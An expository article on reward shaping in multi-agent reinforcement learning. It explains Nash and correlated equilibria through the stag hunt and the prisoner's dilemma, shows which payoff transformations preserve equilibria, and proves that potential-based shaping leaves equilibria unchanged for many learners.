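# Reward shaping and equilibrium-preserving transformations in multi-agent reinforcement learning

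## What separates what agents learn from the solution a designer wants?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several programs at once, such as robots in one warehouse or players in one card game. Each learner's reward then depends on what the others do, and training may not produce the behaviour the designer wanted. One response is reward shaping, which adds extra rewards during training to guide learning. Some of these additions are equilibrium-preserving transformations, which leave the game's set of stable outcomes (the Nash equilibria defined below) unchanged. Game redesign instead changes the payoffs so that a chosen outcome becomes stable. Which method fits depends on why training went wrong.

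### One agent, then several

The standard model of a single agent's problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. Several policies may be optimal, but they all have the same expected return, and at least one of them never randomises. So with one agent, the reward function determines what counts as success, even if the designer wrote the wrong reward.

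In a matrix game, which has no changing state, several agents choose actions at the same time, and each receives a payoff that depends on all their actions. A Markov game, or stochastic game, combines matrix games with Markov decision processes. Several agents act in a shared state that changes with their joint action, and each receives its own reward. A Markov game with one agent is a Markov decision process.

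In a zero-sum game the agents' rewards always add up to zero, so with two agents one's gain is the other's loss, as in rock-paper-scissors. In a common-payoff game every agent receives the same reward, as when a robot team shares a single score. A general-sum game puts no restriction on the rewards, and most situations with separately owned agents are general-sum.

"The best policy" has no fixed meaning when an agent's return depends on what the other agents do, so game theory starts from a weaker notion, the best response. This is a policy that maximises one agent's expected return while the other agents' policies stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the rest. A joint policy's exploitability is the total that the agents could gain by each deviating alone, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. The designer's target solution,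 the joint behaviour training is supposed to produce, may be any Nash equilibrium, the best one for the group, or some particular combination of actions. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) treats choosing that solution concept as part of specifying the learning problem, just as choosing the game is.

### Two small games

The stag hunt comes from a story in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Hunters are tracking a stag when a hare appears, and each must decide whether to keep hunting the stag or take the hare. The payoffs below are those that Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht used in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The first number in each cell goes to the agent choosing the row.

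| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If its partner hunts stag, an agent earns 4 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so stag is its best response. If the partner hunts hare, the agent earns 0 from stag and 2 from hare, so hare is its best response. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for both agents to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare.

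There is a third equilibrium, in which the hunters randomise. Suppose the partner hunts stag with probability p. Hunting stag then gives an average payoff of 4p, and hunting hare gives 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. These are equal when p = 2/3. An agent that is indifferent between its actions has no reason to change how it mixes them, so it is also an equilibrium for both to hunt stag with probability 2/3. Each hunter then gets 8/3 on average, less than the 4 they get from hunting stag together, because they choose differently 4/9 of the time. The best response is stag against a partner who hunts stag more than two thirds of the time, and hare against one who does so less often.

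| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent facing a cooperator gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Facing a defector, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even when agents can randomise. It gives each agent 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3. Mutual cooperation has an exploitability of 2 + 2 = 4, because each agent could gain 2 by switching to defection.

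Both games are general-sum. The two hunters agree on which outcome is best but may still fail to reach it, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each agent's favourite outcome is the other's worst.

When learning does not reach a Nash equilibrium, it often reaches a looser solution concept, such as a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions. When a joint action is drawn from it and each agent is told its own part, no agent gains by switching to a different action. For example, a device could flip a coin and tell both hunters "stag" or both "hare". A hunter told "stag" knows that the partner heard the same, so obeying earns 4 and disobeying earns 3. A hunter told "hare" earns 2 by obeying and 0 by disobeying. Neither gains by disobeying, and they average 3 each, with a pattern of play that no two independent policies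 could produce. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no agent gains by committing to one fixed action before hearing its recommendation.

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, shows that the correlated and coarse concepts coincide in games with two agents and two actions each, so an example where they differ needs a larger game, such as rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a device picks a shape at random and recommends it to both players. They always tie and earn 0, and a player who always played any one shape would also earn 0 on average, so the coarse condition holds. But a player told "rock" knows the other was told the same and can win by switching to paper, so the correlated condition fails.

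These concepts are attractive partly for computational reasons. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026) relaxes Nash equilibrium because finding one is PPAD-hard even in matrix games, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems believed to have no efficient general algorithm. The concepts also match the outcomes of some learning processes. If each agent does no worse on average than the best single fixed action would have done in hindsight, the empirical distribution of the agents' joint actions approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. No comparable guarantee holds for Nash equilibria in general.

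### Learning while the others learn

The simplest way to train several agents is independent learning: each runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own actions and rewards and treats the others as part of the environment. When the other agents' policies are fixed and depend only on the current state, this is exactly right. Agent i then faces a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities average over what the others might do,

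Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the others' joint actions a₋ᵢ and π₋ᵢ is their joint policy. Its rewards average in the same way, and its optimal policy is a best response to the others.

During training, though, the other agents are learning too, so π₋ᵢ in that formula keeps changing. Suppose a hunter's partner hunts stag 90% of the time, which makes stag worth 3.6 and hare 2.9. Later the partner drifts to 50%, and stag is worth 2 and hare 2.5. A learner that averages its experience over two equally long periods will estimate stag at 2.8 and hare at 2.7, and will keep hunting stag when hare has become the better choice. The hunter's return has changed even though the game and its own policy have not. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and it violates the assumption behind the convergence proofs for single-agent algorithms. The survey *Multi-Agent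 Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that independent learners may fail to converge in theory but often perform satisfactorily in practice.

### Four ways to miss the target

Sometimes the reward is correct but the learners rarely receive it. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give the example of soccer, where a player is rewarded or punished only after a goal and must work out which of many earlier actions were responsible. The problem can be much worse with several learners. Suppose that to catch the stag, each hunter must make ten correct moves in a row, choosing from four options each time. A hunter moving at random makes all ten correctly about once in a million attempts, and both hunters do so together about once in a trillion. Intermediate rewards can help them succeed sooner. Lu and colleagues proved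 that one form of intermediate reward, potential-based shaping, leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged.

Learning can also cycle instead of settling at an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán ran two copies of multiplicative weights, a rule that shifts probability towards actions with higher accumulated payoffs, against each other at rock-paper-scissors. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action a third of the time, and both learners started close to it. After 2,000 steps, the first learner's probability of playing rock had drifted from 0.4 to 0.138, and the pair was much further from equilibrium than at the start. The average of their policies over time does converge to the equilibrium, so a designer can recover it by keeping that average instead of the last checkpoint.

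Cycling can also occur in games that aren't purely competitive. Albrecht and colleagues describe an analysis by Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010) of independent Q-learning, in which each agent keeps a running estimate of the value of each of its actions. In an idealised version with infinitesimally small learning steps, agents playing the prisoner's dilemma can behave chaotically, never settling, and earn more on average than they would from mutual defection. This is a failure if the designer wants the Nash equilibrium, but not if the designer wants the agents to earn more than they would there.

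In the stag hunt, the more common problem is that learning settles on hare. Policies are close to random at the start of training, so each hunter faces a partner who hunts stag about half the time. Stag is the better choice only when the partner hunts it more than 2/3 of the time, and at one half it earns 2 on average while hare earns 2.5. Each hunter therefore shifts towards hare, which makes stag still less attractive to the other. Christianos and colleagues say this feedback is why many current algorithms end at the worse equilibrium. Starting from more varied policies helps only partly. If each hunter's initial probability of stag is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, both fall below 2/3 in 4/9 of cases, and following the gradient of their own payoffs then always takes both to hare. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) reports experiments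 with slightly different payoffs, in which training found the stag equilibrium less often when a lone stag hunter earned less.

Which equilibrium agents learn depends on the learning rule as well as the payoffs. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyzes a two-stage stag hunt. Its theory predicts hare under log-linear learning, a noisy form of best response, as the noise fades, and stag under a rule designed to seek the best outcome for everyone. In 100 simulated runs, log-linear learning did concentrate on hare. More samples or a larger network will not fix this, because the agents are already at an equilibrium and none can gain by deviating on its own.

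In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that end training at mutual defection have learned successfully, even if the designer wanted mutual cooperation, because mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán points out that a designer who asks for equilibrium in this game has in effect chosen a total payoff of 2 over one of 6. Looser equilibrium concepts don't help, since any distribution that includes cooperation gives some agent a reason to commit to defecting. Repeating the game can make cooperation an equilibrium. If the agents play indefinitely, remember the past and punish any defection by defecting forever after, a cooperator's stream of 3s beats a single 5 followed by 1s whenever γ is above 1/2. But the repeated game is a different game, with policies that condition on history, and defecting in every round is still one of its equilibria.

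These cases can produce similar flat or disappointing reward curves. Exploitability distinguishes some of them. It is zero for two hare hunters and for two defectors, so training one agent at a time any further will not help. It is well above zero for rock-paper-scissors players caught in a cycle and for untrained soccer players, whom a competent opponent would beat easily. Distinguishing the hare hunters from the defectors requires also measuring exploitability at the target outcome, where it is 0 if both hunt stag and 4 if both cooperate.

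The available remedies depend on whether the target is already an equilibrium of the game. It can be one when the reward is too sparse, when learning cycles, or when learning settles at the wrong equilibrium. The designer can then look for changes that alter the path of learning but keep the equilibria, such as potential-based shaping or rescaling an agent's payoffs (a positive affine transformation). If the target is not an equilibrium, as with mutual cooperation, changes that keep the equilibria cannot make it one. The designer has to change the equilibria themselves, for example by fining every defection more than 2, which makes cooperation the best response whatever the other agent does.

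## Which payoff changes leave a game's equilibria as they were?

In the stag hunt, a hunter earns 1 more from stag than from hare if its partner hunts stag, and 2 less if its partner hunts hare. Its best responses depend only on these two differences, so a payoff change that preserves both, or multiplies both by the same positive number, also preserves the equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns 2 less than defecting against a cooperator and 1 less against a defector.

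### Positive affine transformations

A positive affine transformation multiplies all of an agent's payoffs by one positive number and adds an amount, the offset, that depends only on what the other agents do. For two players, write aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ for the row and column players' payoffs when they choose row i and column j. The new payoffs are

a′ᵢⱼ = α·aᵢⱼ + cⱼ and b′ᵢⱼ = β·bᵢⱼ + dᵢ, with α and β both positive.

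The row player's offset cⱼ varies only with the column, which the other player picks, and the column player's offset dᵢ varies only with the row. With n players, agent i's payoff becomes

uᵢ′(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = αᵢ·uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + cᵢ(a₋ᵢ), with αᵢ positive,

where a₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's actions. Each agent can have its own factor, and the offsets can be as large as one likes, in either direction.

This transformation preserves every best response. Suppose the others play some mixture s₋ᵢ. If agent i plays tᵢ, its expected new payoff is αᵢ·uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) plus the average of cᵢ(a₋ᵢ) over the others' actions. That average is the same for every tᵢ, and αᵢ is positive, so the same strategies are best as before. Since this holds for every s₋ᵢ, the Nash equilibria are the same too, including the randomised ones.

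Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023), in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*, prove the same for correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, and for approximate equilibria as long as the tolerance scales with the payoffs. Exploitability, however, depends on the scale. Multiplying one player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by ten raises the exploitability of mutual cooperation from 4 to 22, although both players face the same strategic problem. Marris and colleagues also show that the eight payoffs of a game with two players and two actions each reduce to two numbers, one per player, when games that differ only by these changes are treated as the same. For a hunter, that number is the ratio of +1 to −2, with the sign of each number kept.

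### The stag hunt with an offset

Now subtract 3 from a player's payoff whenever the other player hunts stag.

| Stag hunt with offset | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Hare | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Stag is still better by 1 against a stag hunter and worse by 2 against a hare hunter. Both hunting stag is still an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. The third equilibrium, where each hunts stag with probability 2/3, hasn't moved either. But mutual stag used to pay 4 against 2 for mutual hare, and now it pays 1 against 2. The equilibrium that was better for both hunters has become the worse one. (The two players now receive identical payoffs in every cell, which makes this table a game potential for the original stag hunt.)

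*Axiomatic Approach to Solutions of Games* (Babichenko, 2014) proves that no rule for choosing among equilibria can both ignore offsets and always pick the outcome that is strictly best for everybody when there is one. Such a rule would have to pick stag in the original game and hare in the new one, but it would also have to pick the same outcome in both, because the games differ only by an offset. The same argument applies to any game with two strict pure equilibria, since a large enough offset can make either one the best outcome for all players. A training method whose result depends only on payoff differences will therefore miss the better equilibrium in some games, however well it is tuned.

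Offsets can also remove the dilemma from the prisoner's dilemma. If we subtract from each player's payoff what defecting would have earned, which is 5 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, then defecting always pays 0 and mutual cooperation pays −2 each. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, but no outcome is better for anyone. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) generalizes this by splitting any finite game into three parts. One of them, the nonstrategic part, pays each player an amount that depends only on the others' actions. Changing that part alone can produce a game whose pure Nash equilibria are exactly its Pareto-optimal outcomes, those where no player can do better without another doing worse.

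The same altered dilemma shows why it is hard for a solution concept to ignore offsets without being an equilibrium concept. A rule that ignores offsets and recommends mutual cooperation in the original game must also recommend it here, where each player would get −2 but could guarantee itself 0 by defecting. Babichenko proves that any offset-invariant rule that always gives players at least what they can guarantee with a single action must recommend only equilibria (coarse correlated ones, if the rule can recommend correlated play).

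### Why only these changes work for every game

*Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) determines whether any other payoff changes have the same guarantee, among those that treat each cell of the payoff table separately. In the later conference version, Tewolde and Conitzer (2024) call these changes separable.

A separable transformation replaces player i's payoff uᵢ(k) in each cell k with hᵢₖ(uᵢ(k)), where the functions hᵢₖ can differ across players and cells and can be discontinuous. By Tewolde's theorem, for any fixed set of at least two players with at least two actions each, a separable transformation leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged in every game with those players and actions if and only if it is a positive affine transformation. Preserving every best response in all these games is an equivalent condition.

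The proof applies the transformation to particular games. In a game that pays everyone the same amount z in every cell, all joint strategies are equilibria. They remain equilibria only if player i's new payoff doesn't depend on its own action, so the functions can vary only with the other players' actions. In games where everyone except player i gets 0 everywhere, the equilibria are exactly the joint strategies in which player i plays a best response, so a transformation that keeps all equilibria must keep all best responses. When an opponent mixes equally between two actions, player i chooses between two of its own actions by comparing what one gains against the opponent's first action with what it loses against the second. The transformation has to preserve the result of that comparison for all payoffs, so equal payoff gaps must turn into equal gaps, at every payoff level and in every column.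 An increasing function with this property is a straight line, and the slope must be the same in every column.

The theorem excludes some transformations that preserve the order of the payoffs, such as cubing. Cubing every payoff in the stag hunt gives 64 for mutual stag, 8 for mutual hare, and, when the hunters choose differently, 27 for hare and 0 for stag. Both pure equilibria survive because the order is unchanged, but the mixed equilibrium moves. The probability of the partner choosing stag at which a hunter is indifferent drops from 2/3 to 8/45, about 0.18. A hunter whose partner flips a coin now does better with stag, whereas before it did better with hare.

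The other near miss doubles a hunter's payoffs only when its partner hunts stag. The advantages become +2 and −2, so the point of indifference moves to 1/2. Marris and colleagues show that equilibria move predictably under changes of this type. The new equilibrium comes from dividing the probability of each action by the factor attached to it, then rescaling so that the probabilities add to 1. Here the partner's probability of hunting stag halves from 2/3 to 1/3, which equals its 1/3 for hare, so each rescales to 1/2. This method works for Nash and correlated equilibria, but the same paper gives a counterexample for coarse correlated equilibria, using a rescaled rock-paper-scissors.

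### Changes that suit one game

The theorem covers payoff changes that preserve equilibria in every game, but a designer usually has only one game, and some games allow more changes than others. The prisoner's dilemma allows many. Raising the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 50 isn't an affine change, because the advantage of cooperating over defecting falls from −2 to −47 against a cooperator but stays at −1 against a defector. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. In the stag hunt, adding the same 45 to the payoff for hunting hare beside a stag hunter stops mutual stag from being an equilibrium. Only positive affine changes preserve all three of the stag hunt's equilibria, because players must stay indifferent when the other hunts stag with probability exactly 2/3, which requires the advantages of hunting stag over hare to stay in the ratio 1 to −2.

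A game can keep its equilibria even when its best responses change. Tewolde and Conitzer give an example due to von Stengel. In the payoffs used here, it amounts to lowering the column player's reward for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 2. The column player would now rather cooperate with a cooperator, but the row player still defects whatever the column player does, so mutual defection is still the only equilibrium.

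Another way around the theorem is to give up treating cells separately. A procedure could repeatedly look for strictly dominated actions, those that do worse than some alternative whatever the other players do, and set their payoffs to a large negative number. As Tewolde and Conitzer point out, this preserves the Nash equilibria of every game but can change best responses. The procedure isn't separable, because identifying a dominated action requires comparing cells. One can also change the list of actions or players, for example by adding a duplicate of an existing action. *Decomposition of games* (2019) studies how duplicate actions interact with the split into potential, harmonic and nonstrategic parts. The equilibria of the enlarged game are easy to describe, but they are not literally the same set as the original game's, and it becomes less clear what counts as "the same game".

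It also matters how much of a game a learning method uses. *Best Response Equivalence* (Morris and Ui, 2003) compares three increasingly strict kinds of equivalence between games. Two games are best-response equivalent if, for every belief about what the others will do, the same actions are best in both. They are better-response equivalent if, for every belief, any two actions are also ranked the same way in both games, even when neither is best. The strictest kind requires one game to be a positive affine transformation of the other.

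Tewolde and Conitzer reproduce an example from Liu that shows the difference. Here are one player's payoffs in two games, where the player has three actions and its opponent has two.

| Action | Game 1: Left | Game 1: Right | Game 2: Left | Game 2: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Bottom | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In both games, Top is the best response if the opponent plays Left more than two thirds of the time, Middle is best if the opponent plays Left less than one third of the time, and Bottom is best in between, so the games are best-response equivalent. But the order of Top and Middle can differ between them. If the opponent plays Left 52% of the time, Top earns more than Middle in game 1 (3.12 to 2.88) and less in game 2 (3.12 to 3.44). Bottom earns 4 in both games, and the difference in order never affects the best response.

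Morris and Ui prove that, apart from some exceptional payoffs, best-response equivalence requires payoff differences to be proportional only between pairs of actions that are both best under some shared belief, and each pair can have its own factor. In the example, the factor is 1 between Top and Bottom and 1/2 between Middle and Bottom, while Top and Middle are never best together. Better-response equivalence requires proportional differences for every pair in which neither action strictly dominates the other. If no action is dominated, this amounts to a positive affine transformation, again apart from exceptional payoffs. Fictitious play, in which each agent best-responds to how often the others have chosen each action so far, depends only on best responses, so it behaves identically in the two games above if ties are broken the same way. A learner that randomises according to the size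 of payoff differences will behave differently in them.

There is no efficient general test for whether a payoff change has kept a game's equilibria, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Du, in *On the complexity of deciding bimatrix games similarity* (2008), proved that deciding whether two two-player games share even one equilibrium is NP-complete, and that deciding whether their equilibrium sets are identical is co-NP-hard. Tewolde and Conitzer add that with three or more players it is also co-NP-hard to decide whether two games have the same best responses. Checking whether one game is a positive affine transformation of another only requires solving a system of linear equations, which is a good practical reason to stick to affine changes where they suffice. Affine changes can also make a game easier to solve. There is an efficient way to find out whether a two-player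 game is a positive affine transformation of a zero-sum game, and if it is, zero-sum methods will find an equilibrium.

### What survives an offset, and what survives rescaling

Some work targets solution concepts other than Nash equilibrium. In a logit quantal response equilibrium, each agent chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(λ × the action's expected payoff), given how the others play, so mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. When λ is 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as λ grows it approaches a best response. In a Stackelberg solution, one agent, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other responds to it. Risk dominance compares two equilibria of a two-player, two-action game and selects the one with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone.

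In the table, "rescaling" means multiplying each agent's payoffs by a positive factor that can differ between agents.

| Solution concept | Opponent-dependent offset | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Survives: gains from deviating don't change | Survives: each gain keeps its sign |
| Correlated equilibrium | Survives: the offset is the same whether an agent obeys its recommendation or not | Survives: each gain from disobeying keeps its sign |
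| Coarse correlated equilibrium | Survives: the offset has the same average whether an agent commits to one action or follows the device | Survives: each gain from committing keeps its sign |
| Logit quantal response equilibrium | Survives: the probabilities depend only on payoff differences | Changes, unless λ is divided by the same factor: larger differences make mistakes rarer |
| Stackelberg solution | Can change: the leader influences the follower's action, and so its own offset | Survives: the follower's responses and the leader's preferences are the same |
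| Risk dominance | Survives: losses from deviating don't change | Survives: both products grow by the same factor |
| Pareto ranking | Can change: an offset can raise one outcome above another for everyone | Survives: each agent ranks the outcomes as before |
| Total welfare | Can change: the offsets enter the sum | Ranking survives only if all agents share one factor |

The entries for quantal response matter in practice because rescaling payoffs can change the equilibria. With λ = 1, the stag hunt has a single logit equilibrium, in which each hunter chooses stag about 20% of the time. Multiplying all payoffs by ten produces three, with stag chosen almost never, about 69% of the time or almost always. The Nash equilibria stay the same. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) notes that logit response is unaffected by adding a constant but not by rescaling.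 *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) fits λ to the choices of language models. Multiplying the payoffs by s divides the fitted λ by s, so the paper also reports a version of λ normalised by the size of the payoffs. Garrido-Merchán pairs quantal response equilibrium with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which pays agents a bonus for acting unpredictably. If the bonus is fixed, rescaling the rewards changes what the agents are trained to do.

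The stag hunt illustrates the Stackelberg entry. The follower matches the leader's action, so the leader gets 4 by committing to stag and 2 by committing to hare, and it commits to stag. With the offset, those payoffs become 1 and 2, so it commits to hare. An offset on the follower's payoffs alone would not change either player's choice, because the leader's action is already fixed when the follower chooses.

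In the stag hunt, each player loses 1 by leaving mutual stag and 2 by leaving mutual hare. The products of these losses are 1 and 4, so hare is risk-dominant, and it remains so under any opponent-dependent offset. Noisy independent learners tend to end at the risk-dominant equilibrium, as Garrido-Merchán notes, and such an offset can't fix that, no matter how much it raises the payoffs for mutual stag.

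Rescaling one player's payoffs can change which outcome has the highest total payoff, even when it leaves the equilibria as they were. In the prisoner's dilemma the total is highest, at 6, when both players cooperate. Multiplying the row player's payoffs by 10 makes the total 33 when both cooperate but 50 when the row player defects against a cooperator. A designer who normalises each agent's rewards separately and then maximises the sum may well be pursuing a different goal from the original one. In a team with a common reward, difference rewards are also offsets, because they subtract an amount that depends only on the other agents' actions.

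### When the agents meet again

All of this assumes that the agents choose once. The proof relies on the other agents' actions being outside agent i's control, but in a repeated game, an agent's action can affect what the others do later. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, patient agents can sustain cooperation by threatening permanent defection. With the offset that subtracts 5 when the other player cooperates and 1 when it defects, mutual cooperation gives each agent −2 per round, while always defecting guarantees 0. Cooperation is then no longer an equilibrium, however patient the agents are and whatever punishment they threaten, even though the one-shot game keeps all of its equilibria.

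Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves a game's equilibria unchanged, because it multiplies the whole return by that number. An added reward is guaranteed to preserve the equilibria of a repeated or Markov game only if the agent can't influence that reward's discounted total over the whole course of play.

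## How does potential-based shaping work with many learners?

To train, a learner needs a signal that depends on what it just did, but no agent may influence the added reward's discounted total. Potential-based shaping meets both requirements by adding bonuses that the agent later has to give back.

### The formula and why its terms cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed the method for a single agent. The designer chooses a shaping potential Φ, which gives every state a number, higher for states that look more promising. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward

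F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor in the agent's own return. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, the operations researcher Porteus had established a similar result in 1975.

Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of its extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The discounted sum of the shaping rewards is [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …, in which γΦ(s₁) cancels between the first and second terms, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels between the second and third, and so on. After T steps only −Φ(s₀) and γᵀΦ(s_T) remain. If the task ends, the designer sets Φ to zero in the final state, and if it goes on forever, γᵀ shrinks the last term to zero. The total is then −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did.

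Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show what goes wrong when shaping rewards progress but doesn't penalize moving back. A bicycle receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal worth 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal and nothing for steps away from it. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998, when their simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles around its starting point. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 at each position towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −4. The round trip then earns −2, the same as without shaping.

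Write Vπ(s) for the expected return from state s under a policy π, and Qπ(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a there and following π afterwards. With a prime for the shaped problem, the cancellation gives

V′π(s) = Vπ(s) − Φ(s) and Q′π(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Φ(s).

Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the original and shaped problems have the same optimal policies. Klassen points out that the same shift applies to every policy, so a policy whose return was 0.1 below the best is still exactly 0.1 below it after shaping.

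The ideal potential is the optimal value function. The optimal shaped values are then all zero, so the agent can choose well by looking only at its next shaped reward. Nobody has that function before training, so designers estimate it. In a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes as intended 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated it as −(distance to the goal)/0.8.

### A separate potential for each agent

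In a Markov game every agent i can have its own potential Φᵢ, which may depend on anything in the shared state, including where the other agents are. Some agents can have none. The cancellation works along any sequence of states, no matter who caused the moves, so for every joint policy π

Vᵢ′π(s) = Vᵢπ(s) − Φᵢ(s).

Shaping lowers agent i's return from state s by Φᵢ(s) whatever policy it follows, so if it alone changes its policy, its gain is the same as without shaping. Best responses and Nash equilibria therefore stay the same. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) used this argument to prove that the equilibria are preserved for any number of shaped agents. A game potential, which is a function of the agents' joint action, is unrelated to Φ, but Garrido-Merchán warns that people regularly confuse the two.

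Shaping cannot affect the hunters' choices in the one-shot stag hunt, because the game ends right after they choose and the extra reward is −Φ(s) whatever they do. A version with payoffs delayed by one step avoids this. The hunters' joint choice puts them in one of four states, and on the next step they collect the usual payoffs and the hunt ends. With γ = 0.9, the value from the start is 3.6 for each hunter if both hunt stag, 2.7 for a hunter who hunts hare while the other hunts stag, and 1.8 for each if both hunt hare.

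Now suppose both hunters have a potential of 10 in the state where both went for the stag, and 0 everywhere else. On arriving there, each receives a bonus of 0.9 × 10 = 9. On the next step, each receives the usual 4 plus a shaping reward of −10. The discounted total is 9 + 0.9 × (4 − 10) = 3.6, the same as without shaping, but the positive reward arrives one step earlier.

If the designer gives the bonus of 9 and never subtracts it later, hunting stag together is worth 12.6 to each hunter. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are still equilibria, but in the mixed equilibrium each hunter now hunts stag with probability 2/13 instead of 2/3.

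In the prisoner's dilemma, the same delay makes mutual cooperation worth 2.7 and defecting against a cooperator worth 4.5. A bonus of 9 for mutual cooperation that is not subtracted later raises the value of mutual cooperation to 11.7 and makes it an equilibrium. With a potential-based bonus of any size, defecting against a cooperator is still worth 1.8 more than cooperating.

### What else the shift preserves

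Potential-based shaping changes a game less than an opponent-dependent offset does, since such an offset can reverse the agents' shared preference between outcomes or change what a leader commits to. From a fixed start state s₀, shaping subtracts Φᵢ(s₀) from agent i's return, whatever joint policy the agents follow.

Each agent therefore ranks all joint policies as it did before, so an outcome that was better for everyone still is. The joint policy with the highest total return also stays the same, because the total falls by the same sum of potentials for every joint policy. An agent that commits to a policy first makes the same commitment as before, because the follower's best responses don't change and the leader's returns all fall by the same constant. If both hunters have a potential of 2 at the start, mutual stag is worth 1.6 to each and mutual hare −0.2, so stag is still ahead by 1.8.

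Potential-based shaping also preserves correlated equilibria. *Value-Set Iteration* (2025) defines them for Markov games by comparing an agent's Q-values, at the same history and state, for the recommended action and each alternative. Shaping adds −Φᵢ(s) to both sides of the comparison, which cancels. For coarse correlated equilibria, the comparison is between whole returns from the start, and −Φᵢ(s₀) cancels. Logit quantal response equilibria are also unchanged for the same λ, because they depend only on differences between Q-values.

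Because every gain from deviating keeps its exact size, each joint policy has the same exploitability as before, which isn't true of rescaling.

Potential-based shaping also preserves equilibria that rely on threats and punishments, because the shaping terms cancel along every trajectory, even when policies remember the past. For example, suppose the state in a repeated prisoner's dilemma records the last round's actions. With any potential on those states, permanent punishment sustains cooperation for the same values of γ as it does without shaping, whereas an opponent-dependent offset could destroy that equilibrium.

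Potential-based shaping doesn't preserve comparisons between agents' returns. If the first hunter's potential at the start is 2 and the second's is 0, mutual stag gives shaped returns of 1.6 and 3.6, although the hunters' original returns are equal. A designer who cares about the worst-off agent should compare returns under the original rewards, or set every agent's potential to zero at the start.

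### The proof by Lu and colleagues, and the converse

Lu and colleagues proved the same theorem state by state instead of along trajectories. They start with an equilibrium of the original game. In each state, the agents' equilibrium Q-values form a matrix game, and the equilibrium policies in that state are an equilibrium of that matrix game. Subtracting Φᵢ(s) from all of agent i's entries doesn't change how its policies compare, because action probabilities sum to 1 and every policy's expected value therefore shifts by the same amount.

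The proof must still show that these reduced entries are the Q-values of the shaped game. Agent i's original Q-value is the expected reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Lu and colleagues add and subtract γΦᵢ(s′) inside that expectation. The added term combines with −Φᵢ(s) to form the shaping reward, and the subtracted term reduces the next state's value by Φᵢ(s′). The reduced values therefore satisfy the shaped game's recursive equation, so the same policies form an equilibrium there. Applying the potential −Φᵢ to the shaped game restores the original game, so the converse also holds.

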